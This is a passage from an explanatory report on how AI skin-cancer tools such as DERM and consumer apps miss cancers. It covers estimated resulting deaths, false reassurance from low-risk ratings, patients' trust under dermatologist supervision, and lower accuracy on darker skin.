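The type of cancer can matter more than the number missed. In the London study by Marsden and colleagues, DERM at its routine settings missed 4 of 67 cancers, or about 5 per 1,000 lesions, the same rate as in the breast example. But all four were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely kill. In the much larger set of British results, DERM missed about 0.65 melanomas per 1,000 lesions. *Impact of Wide Local Excision on Melanoma Patient Survival* reports survival of 98.5% for melanomas up to 0.75 mm thick, 93.9% for those between about 1.5 and 4 mm, and 76.5% for those of 4 mm or more. If delay moved every missed melanoma from the first group to the second, it would cause 0.65 × 0.046 = 0.03 deaths per 1,000 lesions.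 If it moved them all to the third, it would cause 0.14.

These calculations compare a wrong score with a correct diagnosis, but doctors miss cancers too. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* reports that at one hospital in the north-west of England, DERM had a sensitivity of 95.3% and dermatologists 88.5%. If 60 of every 1,000 patients had cancer, DERM would miss about 3 and the dermatologists about 7. But DERM raised more false alarms, as 46.5% of its positive results were correct, compared with 62.1% of the dermatologists'.

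### False reassurance

A low score harms a patient only if it changes what she does. MDedge reports that the 50 people in the Dutch pilot study already wanted to see their family doctor, and half said they would not go if the app gave them a low rating.

Suppose 1,000 people who plan to see a doctor use an app first, 20 of them have a melanoma, and the app rates two of the melanomas as low risk. If half of the people with low ratings then skip the visit, one melanoma goes undiagnosed for longer. If the same 1,000 people had not planned to see a doctor, the two with missed melanomas would be no worse off than without the app, and the other 18 might be diagnosed earlier. The balance of harm and benefit therefore depends on who uses the app as well as how often it is wrong.

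Apps can miss especially dangerous cancers. HealthDay (2021) describes a test of a certified consumer app on photographs of two such cancers. The app rated 5 of 28 Merkel cell carcinomas and 7 of 35 amelanotic melanomas, which lack the usual dark colour, as low risk. Because the test used stored images, it could not show whether any patient had put off seeing a doctor.

Having a dermatologist supervise the app could catch some of these errors, but it could also make people more likely to follow the wrong advice that remains. In *Effect Of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients' Trust* (Swain, Masic and colleagues, 2026), 879 Dutch adults saw four imaginary app results. Participants rated their trust at 77 out of 100 when a dermatologist supervised the advice and 66 when it came from AI alone. Supervision also multiplied the odds that they intended to follow the advice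 by 1.7. Those odds were 2.9 times as high for high-risk results as for low-risk results, so people seem more willing to follow advice to see a doctor than advice not to.

Intentions about an imagined mole are a poor guide to behaviour with a real one, because people with a real mole have to live with it, may see it change and may have a worried spouse. The participants came from a hospital's patient panel, and a fifth had already had skin cancer, so they may also have been unusually cautious. The Dutch insurance claims also suggest that many app users seek care despite a low rating.

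### Later diagnosis in people with darker skin

People with darker skin who get melanoma are more likely to die of it, partly because they tend to see a doctor later. Dowie (2025), in *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, cites a 2016 review for this. The review was published before British hospitals began using the AI tool DERM, so AI scores cannot have created the gap, though they could widen it.

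Dowie found that most studies of image classifiers reported lower accuracy on darker skin. In one test, ChatGPT running GPT-4o detected 100% of melanomas on the lightest skin, 29% on intermediate skin and 43% on the darkest, but the confidence intervals imply that these groups contained only about five, seven and seven melanomas. In the newer test by Shah and Agarwal, which included the same model, four apps together missed 62.5% of melanomas across all skin tones, so poor performance was not confined to darker skin.

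Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctors Express Concerns Over Skin Cancer Screening Apps Despite Benefits* describes a Dutch study in which healthcare providers also worried that apps would miss cancers because of a patient's skin tone. Their worry is a reasonable inference from the image tests, but it is not evidence that patients have been diagnosed later. Dowie likewise presents delayed diagnosis as a possible result of a lack of diversity in training images.

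To measure the effect, researchers would need to record skin tone, the score and the melanoma's thickness at diagnosis, and compare patients whose care involved a classifier with similar patients whose care did not. Lower accuracy on darker skin would matter less if a dermatologist checked every low score. NICE requires a health professional to do this for patients with black or brown skin who use DERM. Lower accuracy would matter more in a consumer app, because a person with a melanoma on the sole of the foot might see a low rating and never book an appointment.
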